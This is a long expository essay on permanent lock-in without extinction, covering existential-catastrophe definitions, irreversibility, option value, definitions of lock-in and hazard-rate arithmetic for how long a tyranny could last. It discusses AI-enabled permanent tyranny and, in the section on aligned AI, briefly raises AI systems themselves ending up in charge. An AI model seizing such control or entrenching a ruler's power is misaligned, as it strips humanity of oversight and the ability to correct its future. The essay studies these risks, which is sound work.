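# Permanent lock-in without extinction as an irreversible harm

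## Background: catastrophe without extinction

Permanent lock-in without extinction is an outcome in which humanity survives but permanently loses its chance of a much better future. A war or an engineered pandemic could kill everyone. Under lock-in, people would still work, marry and raise children, but they and their descendants would live under an order that nobody could ever change for the better, such as a world government that no revolt could topple or a creed that nobody even wished to question any more.

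Philosophers who study threats to humanity's future use the term "existential catastrophe" for an event that permanently destroys most of what that future could have been worth, whether or not anyone dies. Definitions vary, but they have always included some outcomes in which humanity survives. Aird (2020), in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, traces the idea to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote of outcomes that would either kill off intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

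Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects defining existential catastrophe as extinction, even after refining the definition in two ways. The first refinement is to count only premature extinction, because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. The second is to count the extinction of all intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth, rather than of *Homo sapiens* alone. The disappearance of our species doesn't matter in itself, since successors with minds and feelings like ours might carry on everything worth having. Greaves rejects the refined definition because it leaves out cases that look about as bad. A nuclear war might leave a remnant at subsistence level that never rebuilds, climate change might permanently shrink the number of people the planet can feed, and an oppressive regime might use advanced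 technology to take permanent control of the whole world.

Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This definition only works if premature extinction is enormously bad, which some philosophers deny. They may hold that nobody is wronged by never coming to exist, or that preventing suffering matters far more than adding happiness. Greaves points out that even these philosophers are likely to consider a permanent totalitarian takeover bad enough to be an existential catastrophe.

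For Ord, a catastrophe can leave some minor kinds of flourishing, or a remote chance of recovery, as long as most of humanity's potential is lost. If the future could be far better than the present, merely freezing the present in place would qualify, even though it might not look like a disaster. Aird quotes Ord's comparison with parents who choose not to educate their child. The child feels no immediate pain, but the choice may have determined the course of the child's life.

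*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes a test for permanence from Ord's book. A terrible regime meets the test if it is a turning point after which humanity's chance of a worthy future is almost gone, even once the regime itself has ended. It need not be impossible to escape or last millions of years. A regime that eventually falls and leaves those chances intact was only a dark age. The people living under it could not be sure whether they were in a dark age or a permanent catastrophe. Greaves imagines an observer just after an AI-assisted takeover of the world, who has every reason to think it permanent but still cannot rule out that it will collapse within a few years.

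### Ways of surviving badly

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) sorts existential catastrophes by their relation to technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. In extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or levels off. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but a later event permanently ruins them.

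Ord instead sorts catastrophes into three classes by which features of the future get locked in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia).

Bostrom and Ord would classify a world tyranny differently. If its rulers banned further research to keep themselves safe, Bostrom would class it as permanent stagnation. If they developed technology as far as possible and used it to oppress everyone, he would class it as a flawed realisation. Ord would class both as unrecoverable dystopias. His scheme is easier to use for questions about tyranny and bad values, while Bostrom's is a useful reminder that a civilisation can go permanently wrong even when its technology is fully developed.

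Ord then divides the dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. The most familiar kind is the enforced dystopia, which a few people want and impose on the rest. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard depiction. The entry on dystopia at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, suggests North Korea as an example limited to one country.

A dystopia can persist even when nobody wants it, because people can trap one another. The same entry retells a thought experiment by the writer Scott Alexander about a society with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anybody who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system but complies because the others would kill anyone who stopped. The system can last without a tyrant because the citizens have no way to all stop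 at once.

The world that ruins humanity's future might also be one that most people want. Ord's examples, which Aird lists, include a world that never recognises some important form of injustice, a world bound forever to a single fundamentalist religion, and a world where humanity deliberately hands over to successors that turn out to be worth much less, such as machines that cannot feel. Bostrom has described the last possibility in more detail, as a highly complex society in which nothing is conscious, so there is nobody whose welfare matters.

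Whether a given world belongs on the list depends partly on one's moral theory. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might call it a dystopia if everyone permanently had the life of a comfortable citizen of a rich country, because almost all the attainable happiness would be lost. Someone who cares above all about preventing suffering might see no catastrophe in Bostrom's unconscious society. Classifying enforced dystopias depends much less on moral theory, because few theories imply that a world in which most people live in misery under permanent compulsion is acceptable. This is one reason to begin with tyranny.

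### AGI, aligned AI and the dominant power

The recent worry about permanent tyranny rests on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) use this definition in *AGI and Lock-in* and note that their argument doesn't require AI smarter than humans. They focus on delegation. Rulers today have to work through people, who have their own ambitions, families and scruples, but an institution with AGI could hand over every task its survival depends on to AI.

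AI would help a ruler only if it did what the ruler wanted. Aligned AI is AI that reliably pursues what those who control it intend, whether or not their intentions are good. An AI system that runs a dictator's secret police as the dictator intends is aligned in this sense. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee alignment. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that enough time and effort would produce an adequate solution. They add that if AI systems keep growing more capable and more numerous without one, the systems themselves could end up in charge, and humanity would lose control of its future that way instead.

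A dominant power is a state, alliance, company or institution that no rival can challenge. The best-known version is the "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with one decision-maker at the top. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone. It could also contain as much variety as a liberal state does now.

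Bostrom thinks a good singleton could bring large benefits, such as ending arms races that separate states cannot end on their own. He worries that a bad one would escape the pressures that usually correct bad governments. When a single country adopts a ruinous system today, its rivals may overtake or invade it, some of its people leave, foreign inventions reach it, and reformers can point to more successful neighbours. These pressures all depend on other countries, which would not exist under a single world government. Bostrom adds that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every challenge from within.

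### Where the question comes from

Fears of this sort are older than AI. *The precipice* describes existential risk as a highly influential idea of the twentieth century, but because nuclear war was the dominant danger, philosophers debated it as "nuclear ethics" until the end of the Cold War made it less urgent. Over the same decades, the regimes of Hitler and Stalin led Orwell and others to imagine a totalitarian state with absolute control over the entire world. The economist Bryan Caplan examined that possibility as a global risk in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Leaders of AI companies now raise it too. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on the dangers of AI, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed "empowering authoritarians" among the essay's warnings.

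Some people conclude that AGI calls for exceptional restraint. Governments normally let a technology spread, watch what goes wrong and correct it, which works when the harms are limited and recoverable. If the harm from AGI could be unbounded and irreversible, there might be no chance to correct it afterward, and governments would have to act before they had conclusive evidence, such as by deciding which systems a company may build or release. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) describes the underlying question as whether AI is "normal" and concludes that its dangers are not normal.

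Thompson was answering the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a technology like electricity, the car and the internet. They held that drastic measures against an imagined superintelligence would make matters much worse. Their reply to Thompson, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, cites the history of encryption and nuclear weapons. The US government once treated encryption software as a danger, restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later reversed most of these measures, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. Even for nuclear weapons, where a scarce material made control feasible, nonproliferation took decades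 of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

This exchange is about misuse, mainly cyberattacks and biological weapons, and barely covers permanent tyranny. But critics can make the same reply about tyranny. Nuclear weapons and mass surveillance also once seemed to threaten harm without limit or remedy, and people drew sweeping conclusions from that threat. If AI is the latest such technology, the case for treating it differently from the earlier ones is weak.

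Efforts to prevent a global catastrophe could also make permanent tyranny more likely. A government strong enough to stop anyone on Earth from building a dangerous technology has much of what a world tyrant would need. Caplan fears that alarm over global dangers could push states towards surveillance and union. 80,000 Hours sees value in global cooperation but says it does not know how to weigh the two risks. Either overestimating or underestimating the risk of permanent tyranny through AI could therefore do serious harm.

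### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that AI is different can be put as follows.

1. Past tyrannies ended through a few recurring causes.
2. Earlier technologies left at least one of these causes in force.
3. AI could remove them all.
4. A tyranny without them does harm without limit in time.

80,000 Hours lists three threats to a regime's survival: competition from other states, resistance at home, and the succession problem, which is the risk that a ruler's heirs will want something different. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan describes a dilemma that links succession to foreign competition. A regime lasts only if it gets succession right, but as long as freer countries exist, it has to expose its future leaders to them or fall behind. He concludes that the main technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem, and the main political danger is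 movement towards world government.

The claim about earlier technologies is only that, although informers, wiretaps and nuclear weapons made tyrannies stronger, something that could bring them down always remained. The claim about AI is much stronger, because it requires every possible cause of a tyranny's fall to be removed and none to return. 80,000 Hours sketches how that might happen. In its scenario, a ruler uses a decisive military lead to overcome rivals and automated surveillance to find resistance before it can organise, and an AI system continues to pursue the ruler's aims after the ruler dies.

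"Could" in the third premise refers to what is feasible, and Finnveden and colleagues limit most of their own claims in the same way. Somebody might accept all four premises and still think a permanent tyranny improbable, because they expect that nobody will manage to build one or that the rest of the world will prevent it. "Without limit in time" means that nothing in the regime's own workings, or in the people under it, forces the harm to stop by a certain date, although no regime can outlast the resources it runs on.

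Anyone who accepts the premises has a reason to say that AI-enabled tyranny would differ in kind from earlier tyrannies, because it would be the first with no way of ending. Those who see only a difference of degree usually doubt the second or third premise. They may think that an earlier technology had already come close to removing every cause of a tyranny's end, or that AI would weaken these causes, perhaps severely, without removing all of them.

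## When a harm is irreversible

The argument that AI-enabled tyranny would be something new concludes that its harm would have no limit in time. This is a stronger claim than saying the harm would be irreversible, since many ordinary harms are irreversible and, in a trivial sense, so is every event. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), gives the example of someone who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working. Because time runs in one direction, that person can never get the afternoon back, and a couple who divorce will always have been married. Any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, so irreversibility alone is no reason to fear one outcome more than another.

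The word "irreversible" also has several technical meanings. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks whether each only describes a change or also partly evaluates it. In the thermodynamic sense, heat that has spread from a stove through a cold room will not gather back into the stove, which doesn't imply that the change is bad. A doctor who calls nerve damage irreversible means that no treatment will restore a function the patient presumably misses. An economist calls spending irreversible if the buyer cannot recover the money, as with an advertising campaign.

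Environmental scientists often use "irreversible" without saying which meaning they intend. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) examined 91 scientific articles that made substantial use of these concepts and found that about three-quarters never defined them. Some articles used "irreversible" categorically, for changes such as extinction that can never be undone, while others used it for changes that can't be undone within a span of time that matters to people. A melted ice sheet, for example, might grow back over geological time, but that is too slow to help people living on coasts today.

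Whether a harm counts as irreversible depends heavily on the time span used to judge it, as two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, both reprinted by Buhr and colleagues, show. In the panel's fifth assessment, a changed state was irreversible if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the change itself had taken. In the sixth, recovery has to take substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". Soldiers can seize a government overnight, so the older definition, applied to politics, would make almost every coup irreversible, including one that collapsed within a year. The newer definition can't be applied until someone chooses a time scale. Two influential papers on climate tipping points use a "political" horizon of less than a century and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A dictatorship that lasted 150 years would be irreversible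 on the political horizon but not on the ethical one.

Whether a change is irreversible also depends on who is trying to reverse it. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, define irreversibility for a particular party, which can be one person or the whole of humanity. A change is irreversible for that party if its effects will probably last at least the party's lifetime, if the party neither has nor can acquire the means to undo them, and if the change destroys something without a substitute or creates something without an equivalent. Their main case is Tanzania, whose government leased land to foreign investors for 99 years. The country will get the land back, but only after the smallholders who farmed it have died. Similarly, a law against homosexuality may be irreversible for the minority it targets, who cannot repeal it, but easily reversible for the government that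 passed it.

A claim that a harm is irreversible is incomplete unless it states what cannot be restored, for whom, with what resources and over what period.

### Five test cases

Murder is the simplest case, because no amount of money or time can restore the victim's life. A court can award money to the family, but this compensates for the loss without reversing it. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that a loss can be irreparable even when something can be done about it, because the remedy is inadequate or because outsiders can never tell whether it is adequate.

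Whether a species' extinction is an irreversible harm depends partly on why people valued the species. In Pols and Romijn's example, if another large plant-eater took over the Javan rhinoceros's role, the ecosystem might work much as before, but anyone who valued the rhinoceros for itself would still have lost it. Biologists may one day be able to recreate some extinct animals, so even extinction, a standard example of a categorical loss, may be irreversible only with present technology.

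A language can sometimes be revived after its last speaker dies if people have written it down. Cornish died out as a community language by about 1800, and enthusiasts revived it in the twentieth century from surviving plays and other texts. What they speak is partly a reconstruction, but it is a living language. Pols and Romijn therefore seem to go too far in saying that a language is lost to all of humanity when its last speaker dies, though they would be right about Cornish if nobody had written it down.

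A fire in 1922 destroyed most of the Public Record Office in Dublin, along with centuries of Irish records. Historians have since pieced together part of the collection from copies and transcripts in other archives. Where no copy existed, no amount of money can recover the information. Whether a loss is reversible can therefore depend on what people did before it happened. Likewise, a free society would be easier to rebuild if books, exiles and memories of it survived than if its conquerors had destroyed every trace.

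A constitution that forbids its own amendment is irreversible in a much weaker sense. Germany's Basic Law partly does this by barring any amendment that would affect certain principles, among them human dignity and the division of the country into states. But the Basic Law itself allows the German people to adopt a new constitution, and a revolution could overthrow the old one. The bar holds only as long as judges, officials and citizens respect it, though people who could change an arrangement may still never do so. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends partly on whether an effect would fade once people stopped sustaining it or somebody would have to work to reverse it. Making something hard to reverse can also be a benefit, as the drafters of the Basic Law had reason to think after watching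 the Nazis use legal forms to dismantle a democracy.

### The value of waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in one paper, and Claude Henry in another, explained why an irreversible decision calls for extra caution. In Arrow and Fisher's example, as Sunstein retells it, the authorities must either keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, and they do not yet know enough about the costs and benefits. They can still log the forest later if they keep it now, but they cannot get it back once they log it. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authorities should subtract the value of the options that logging destroys from its expected benefits.

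The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, uses invented numbers to illustrate a similar choice between forest and farmland. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something valuable, such as useful genetic information, and 60 if it turns out to contain little. Converting it after a delay is worth 140 in either case. An owner who waits to find out therefore gets 320 or 140, while one who has promised to keep the forest whatever happens gets 320 or 60. Waiting is better than an irrevocable promise to preserve, even though preserving looks like the cautious choice.

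The same reasoning applies to a choice between two social orders. Suppose each is equally likely to be the right one, and the right one is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing. A society that chooses irrevocably now can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. If it waits until the answer is clear, and waiting reduces the value by 5, it gets 100 − 5 = 95. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The OECD measures it as the value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate choice, so a society that chooses irrevocably now forfeits an option value of 95 − 50 = 45.

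The loss comes from the choice being irrevocable. If the society could switch without destroying any value as soon as the answer became clear, it could pick either order now, correct a wrong pick later, and end up with about 100. But switching usually destroys some value. Because there is an even chance of having to switch, choosing now is worth 100 minus half the value that switching would destroy. Waiting is better only if switching would destroy more than 10. If it would destroy 100, nobody would bother to switch, and the choice would be irrevocable in practice even if it could still be undone.

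According to the OECD chapter, waiting is justified only if there is something to learn, in addition to uncertainty and irreversibility. If the society would know no more after the delay, it would lose 5 by waiting and still face even odds, leaving it with an expected 45 instead of 50. Someone who is 95% sure which order is right expects 95 from either choosing now or waiting, and someone surer than that has no reason to wait. A ruler convinced of a creed would therefore see no option value in leaving later generations free to reject it. But the option's value to everyone else depends on how likely the ruler is to be right, however sure the ruler feels.

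Waiting can also be risky. Sunstein points out that either choice in a decision often brings irreversible losses. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, but money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered either, and a country that replaces coal with nuclear power takes on other lasting dangers. In the example of the two orders, suppose a rival might use the delay to impose a worthless order of its own. Waiting would still be better than choosing now if the chance of this was below 45%. Above that, the society should choose at once, even though it would be guessing.

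Sunstein also allows that people sometimes have good reason to give up flexibility. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected to judge badly once he heard the Sirens. A constitution can likewise keep a frightened or greedy majority from doing what it would later regret. This is the best argument for entrenching a good order, but it works only if people have more reason to trust their present judgement than their future judgement. The forest example rests on the opposite assumption, that later decisions will be better because the people making them will know more.

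Legal arguments also use option value. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that regulators who do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. American law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects first. In 1989 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, reasoned that courts should sometimes halt a project until the agency has done the study, because officials seldom tear down what they have nearly finished. A half-built road through a wilderness can still be removed, but removal becomes less likely as more of the road is built.

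How much option value matters in practice varies. The OECD chapter describes work by Bulte and colleagues on tropical forests in Costa Rica, where option value justified keeping more forest but made much less difference than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, argues that the case for holding back from irreversible investment under uncertainty applies more widely than economists had recognised. But the case fails if people are very reluctant to trade consumption at one time for consumption at another. The 45 in the example is large because one order is worthless and waiting loses little value. If the worse order were worth 90, choosing now would be worth 95, the same as waiting.

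### Worse in itself, or only longer

Option value explains why people should hesitate before an irreversible choice, but it doesn't settle whether a harm that has already happened is worse for being irreversible. On one view, irreversibility only makes a harm last. Sunstein calls it "a kind of amplifier" because it makes a serious harm more serious but doesn't make a trivial one serious. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, for example, but people don't take special precautions against it.

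The other view is that some losses are bad in a way that their size and duration do not capture. Sunstein takes this idea from environmental ethics. People who mourn the loss of the last tigers mean that something unique is gone and that nothing else, money included, is the same kind of good. Sunstein adds that a unique good is not infinitely valuable. Even to protect their friends and children, people take some precautions but not others. So this view does not justify unlimited sacrifice to prevent an irreversible loss.

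According to Pols and Romijn, an irreversible harm differs from a reversible one because it permanently closes off some of people's options. It may also damage their ability to recover, making each further harm harder to reverse than the last. For example, a village that loses its customs for sharing water may be unable to cope with the next drought.

Irreversibility might be bad in itself, or it might make a harm worse only by making it last longer. Two hypothetical dictatorships show the difference. Both lasted fifty years and caused the same suffering, but the subjects of the first could have overthrown it at any time and never realised this, while the subjects of the second had no chance. If irreversibility matters only because it prolongs harm, the two were equally bad. Anyone who thinks the second was worse must believe that its subjects lost something besides their welfare, presumably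 their power over their own future. But powerlessness can be temporary too, so it may be the powerlessness that is bad in itself, while permanence again only makes it last longer.

Permanence may still add a harm of its own, because later events can change the significance of an earlier wrong. Decades after the Khmer Rouge lost power in Cambodia, a tribunal backed by the United Nations convicted three of the people responsible for its crimes. The convictions did not undo the killings, but they put on record that the dead had been wronged. The victims of a tyranny that never ended would never get that recognition. People will disagree about how much this should count, but the argument about AI does not depend on it. A tyranny that lasted long enough would be a catastrophe even if irreversibility only amplified its other harms.

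### Irreversible and unbounded harm

The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia from April 1975 until January 1979, when a Vietnamese invasion drove them from the capital. Somewhere between 1.5 and 2 million of the country's about 8 million people died from execution, starvation, overwork and disease. Nobody can undo those deaths, but the harm was bounded because the regime fell and most of the killing stopped.

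If a regime does the same amount of harm every year, the total is the yearly harm times the number of years. For example, a murderous regime that does 1,000 units of harm a year for four years would do 4,000 in total. A milder regime that does 10 units a year would reach the same total after 400 years, and after 10,000 years it would have done 100,000 units, 25 times as much as the murderous one.

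This arithmetic works only if many small harms can together be worse than a few terrible ones. Some philosophers deny this, at least for very small harms, and would say that no number of headaches is as bad as one person's torture. The comparison is less open to this objection if the milder regime still seriously harms individuals, for example by imprisoning dissenters or forcing people into marriages, but harms fewer people each year.

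Harm can also continue forever while its total stays finite. If the milder regime softened, doing half as much harm each century as in the one before, its total would approach but never exceed 2,000 units. Discounting can also keep the total finite. Economists often give future costs less weight the further off they are, and at a rate of 1% a year, 10 units of harm every year forever count as only about 1,000 units today. By that measure, the permanent regime would be less bad than the four-year one. Toby Ord and many other philosophers reject this use of discounting, because suffering is no less bad for happening later. The total harm is therefore unbounded only if the regime lasts forever, its yearly harm does not dwindle away, and future victims count as much as present ones.

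The Khmer Rouge did irreversible harm, but their rule ended. Under a permanent tyranny, the hold on power would itself be irreversible, so the regime could go on harming each new generation. Even if it killed no one and all its wrongs could be put right by freeing prisoners and returning land, there would never be a later government to do it.

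## When a society is locked in, and how long permanent is

Writers on the long-term future say a society is "locked in" once it has passed a point of no return, but they disagree about what passing that point consists of.

Social scientists also use "lock-in" for something milder. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on gradual paths to disaster from AI, applies the term to choices that become difficult to reverse. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on the environmental risks of AI, reserves it for decisions that effectively put the alternatives out of reach, and uses "path dependence" for those that only make the alternatives more expensive. Even lock-in in this stricter sense can be temporary. A country with many new coal-fired power stations may have no practical alternative to coal for decades, but the stations eventually wear out. By contrast, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about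 the long-term effects of AI, uses the term in *Weak point in most important century lock in* to mean that things such as who is in power stay fixed indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years.

### Four definitions

In *The precipice*, Ord describes lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject this definition because it depends on what somebody can do, and it is often hard to say whose abilities count.

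*AGI and Lock-in* defines the term by predictability instead. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out, and much less afterwards. Finnveden and colleagues measure this uncertainty from the viewpoint of an imagined observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations and can foresee everything except what is effectively unpredictable, such as the weather or the genes of people not yet born. If this observer gave a regime a 99% chance of lasting ten million years, the regime would be locked in, even if all its subjects expected it to fall next year.

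The philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows of, but in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An event has persistently path-dependent effects if it could easily have gone otherwise and its effects should last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and change how good we should expect the future to be. MacAskill sees no sharp line between lock-in and other path-dependence, because there is no exact amount of uncertainty that must disappear before a society counts as locked in. He also wants to include events whose immediate results do not last. For example, whether the United States or China came to dominate the world might affect the far future even if the winner's system of government later changed dramatically.

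*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) gives a narrower definition, limited to cases where AI lets a small group severely disempower most people. They call the group's power entrenched if it creates "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". This might happen, for example, because a ruler no longer needs generals and officials, or because no rival can catch up with the group in AI.

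All four definitions cover a world dictatorship that has defeated every opponent and whose ruler could not relax its control even if he wanted to. They differ on less simple cases.

### Testing the definitions

Suppose a world dictator could restore free elections with a single order but never will. Ord's definition counts this society as locked in only if the dictator's own abilities are excluded. MacAskill thinks such cases are among the main ones the term should cover. The predictive definition covers them if an informed observer would be confident about what the dictator and any successors will choose. Stead and Hobbs would also count this society as locked in, because they ask whether other people can contest or override the ruler's power.

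A society is harder to classify if its citizens have settled on how to live after centuries of debate. They remain willing to hear objections, but a new one is very unlikely to persuade them. This is lock-in under the predictive definition, which Finnveden and colleagues admit cannot distinguish such a society from one that rashly fixes its first guess. Ord's definition can, because these citizens could still change course. Stead and Hobbs's definition would also exclude this society, since nobody has lost power.

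*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. Its mathematical model has N agents, made up of people and AI systems that learn from each other and trust each other to degrees λ₁ and λ₂. The outcome depends on whether (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1. When this value was 0.9, the group's belief moved towards the truth, but when it was 1.1, the group settled on a falsehood in all 15 simulations. With 101 agents, the threshold is reached when both degrees of trust are only 0.1. The paper proposes loss of diversity as a measurable sign of lock-in. But a group also loses diversity when it agrees on the truth, so this sign alone would not distinguish a thoughtful consensus from an entrenched mistake.

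Rulers might also design a population to approve of them. MacAskill thinks this is much more likely after AGI than a dictatorship whose subjects secretly hate it, since most new minds would probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody had chosen. The regime would not need to watch citizens who were certain never to rebel. If those citizens had the votes and weapons to remove it, it would be unclear under Ord's definition whether the society was locked in. Cases like this led Finnveden and colleagues to reject the definition.

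Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours. This definition also has trouble with people who favour whatever the regime does. They always get what they favour, so on a literal reading they might not count as disempowered. Stead and Hobbs could reply that shaping people's beliefs is itself a way of disempowering them, and they do list it as one. That is a good reply when a regime manipulates people who used to think differently, but it is less clearly right about people who never had any other preferences to lose.

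A civilisation might grow for a thousand years, collapse, and start again, over and over. No state of this society is permanent, but MacAskill gives boom-and-bust cycles as an example of lock-in that too strict a definition would miss. The predictive definition includes the cycle if the feature is whether civilisation ever escapes it, but may not if the feature is the population in a particular year, since that may stay uncertain. Stead and Hobbs's definition excludes the cycle because no small group controls it.

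Such a cycle would also probably turn into something else before long, unless something specific kept it going. A commenter on the forum post *Multilateral lock-in* raised this doubt about permanent competition between states. European countries fought one another for centuries, but most now cooperate in the European Union.

The predictive definition gives a usable answer in all four cases. Lock-in is an event after which some important feature of the long-run future is very unlikely to turn out otherwise, and value lock-in is lock-in of the values held by everyone who has power. Neither term implies a bad outcome. People might want to lock in some basic human rights, for example. *AGI and Lock-in* also suggests building institutions that are stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. One way to tell the thoughtful society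 from the rash one is to ask which sources of change remain, because a good enough argument could still change the thoughtful society's mind.

### If the risk stays constant

"Very unlikely to turn out otherwise" doesn't specify how long the feature has to last. For value lock-in, Finnveden and colleagues require at least millions of years. In the forum post *Could a permanent global totalitarian state ever be*, an evolutionary psychologist doubts that any species that reproduces biologically could stay under one social order for nearly that long, because the oppressed would have to go tens of thousands of generations without evolving a greater ability to resist. A million years is 40,000 generations of 25 years each.

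One way to make this doubt precise is with the hazard rate, the chance that a regime ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If the hazard rate is a constant h, its chance of lasting T years is (1 − h)^T, which is about exp(−hT) when h is small. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, points out that a constant hazard rate makes age irrelevant. A regime that had already lasted 500 years would be no more likely to survive the next century than a new one.

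Suppose a regime has a 5% chance of falling in every decade. It would last about 200 years on average, which is long for a dictatorship. But its chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and its chance of surviving a million years is practically zero. If the risk stays constant, however small it is, the chance of surviving for ever is zero. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) applies the same mathematics to anything that might survive, from computer files to civilisations.

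A regime is permanent in practice, however, if it lasts until the resources it depends on run out. A small enough constant risk of collapse is unlikely to end it in that time. *What is existential security*, a forum post about humanity's survival, gives the example of a risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year, which adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime with a constant yearly risk of ending would need that risk to be about 1 in 1.4 million. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that humanity's risk of dying out from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year. The regime's combined risk from coups, revolts, invasions and changes of heart would have to be lower than that upper bound.

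How long a lock-in lasts also depends on what has to end for it to be over. Suppose dictatorships last 50 years on average, but nine out of ten give way to another dictatorship. People would then live under dictatorship for 500 years on average, ten times as long as the average regime lasts. A regime can also outlast its values, if it keeps its name and institutions while the values slowly change.

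### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime that started out with a much larger risk of losing power might still last if that risk kept falling. In an example from MacAskill's Forethought essay, the leaders of a new world government are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make another 20 very likely, then use the 20 to make a further 40 very likely. If they can keep doing this, they have reached what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity".

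MacAskill does not put numbers on the risk at each step, though those numbers matter a great deal. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Risk of falling | Chance of lasting past 1,000 years | Past a million years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in every decade | 0.6% | practically none | none |
| 5% in each term, with terms of 10, 20, 40 years and so on | 70% | 42% | none |
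| The same terms, but the risk also halves each time (5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on) | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the second row, the regime only has to survive 17 terms to pass a million years, because the terms become so long. Ten more terms take it past a billion years, and it has a 25% chance of lasting that long. Its yearly risk of falling keeps shrinking, but it will still fall eventually.

According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the chance of surviving for ever is exp(−H), where H is the hazard rate summed over all future time, so it is above zero only if H is finite. In the second row, every term adds the same amount to H, so H grows without limit. In the third, the risks are 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, which never add up to more than 10%, so H is finite.

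Eubanks compares such cases by asking how long a regime would have to face its initial risk to run the same total risk. If the risk starts at 5% and halves every term, the answer is about two terms, since the chance of surviving two terms at 5% is 0.95², or about 90%. Ord used a similar series in *The precipice* to argue that humanity could have a long future. If the risk of existential catastrophe were 1% this century, 0.9% the next, 0.81% the one after, and so on, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering one.

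The regime in the second row starts with a 42% chance of lasting a million years, which is too low to call it locked in. If it survives its first ten terms, about 10,000 years, the chance of reaching a million rises to 70%, and it keeps rising the longer the regime survives. *AGI and Lock-in* likewise allows that an institution could become more stable gradually, with no sharp point at which value lock-in happens. Gradual lock-in would be easier to begin, because the rulers could spread the effort and expense over centuries, start before they had all the technology they needed, and put off deciding exactly which values to fix.

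MacAskill infers that the point of no return could come well before anyone had the means to make a regime permanent. His example is the American constitution, whose liberal values have lasted in recognisable form for over 250 years. If the United States later built a world order in which AI enforced those values, its founders would have influenced the far future even though they had no technology for making their values permanent.

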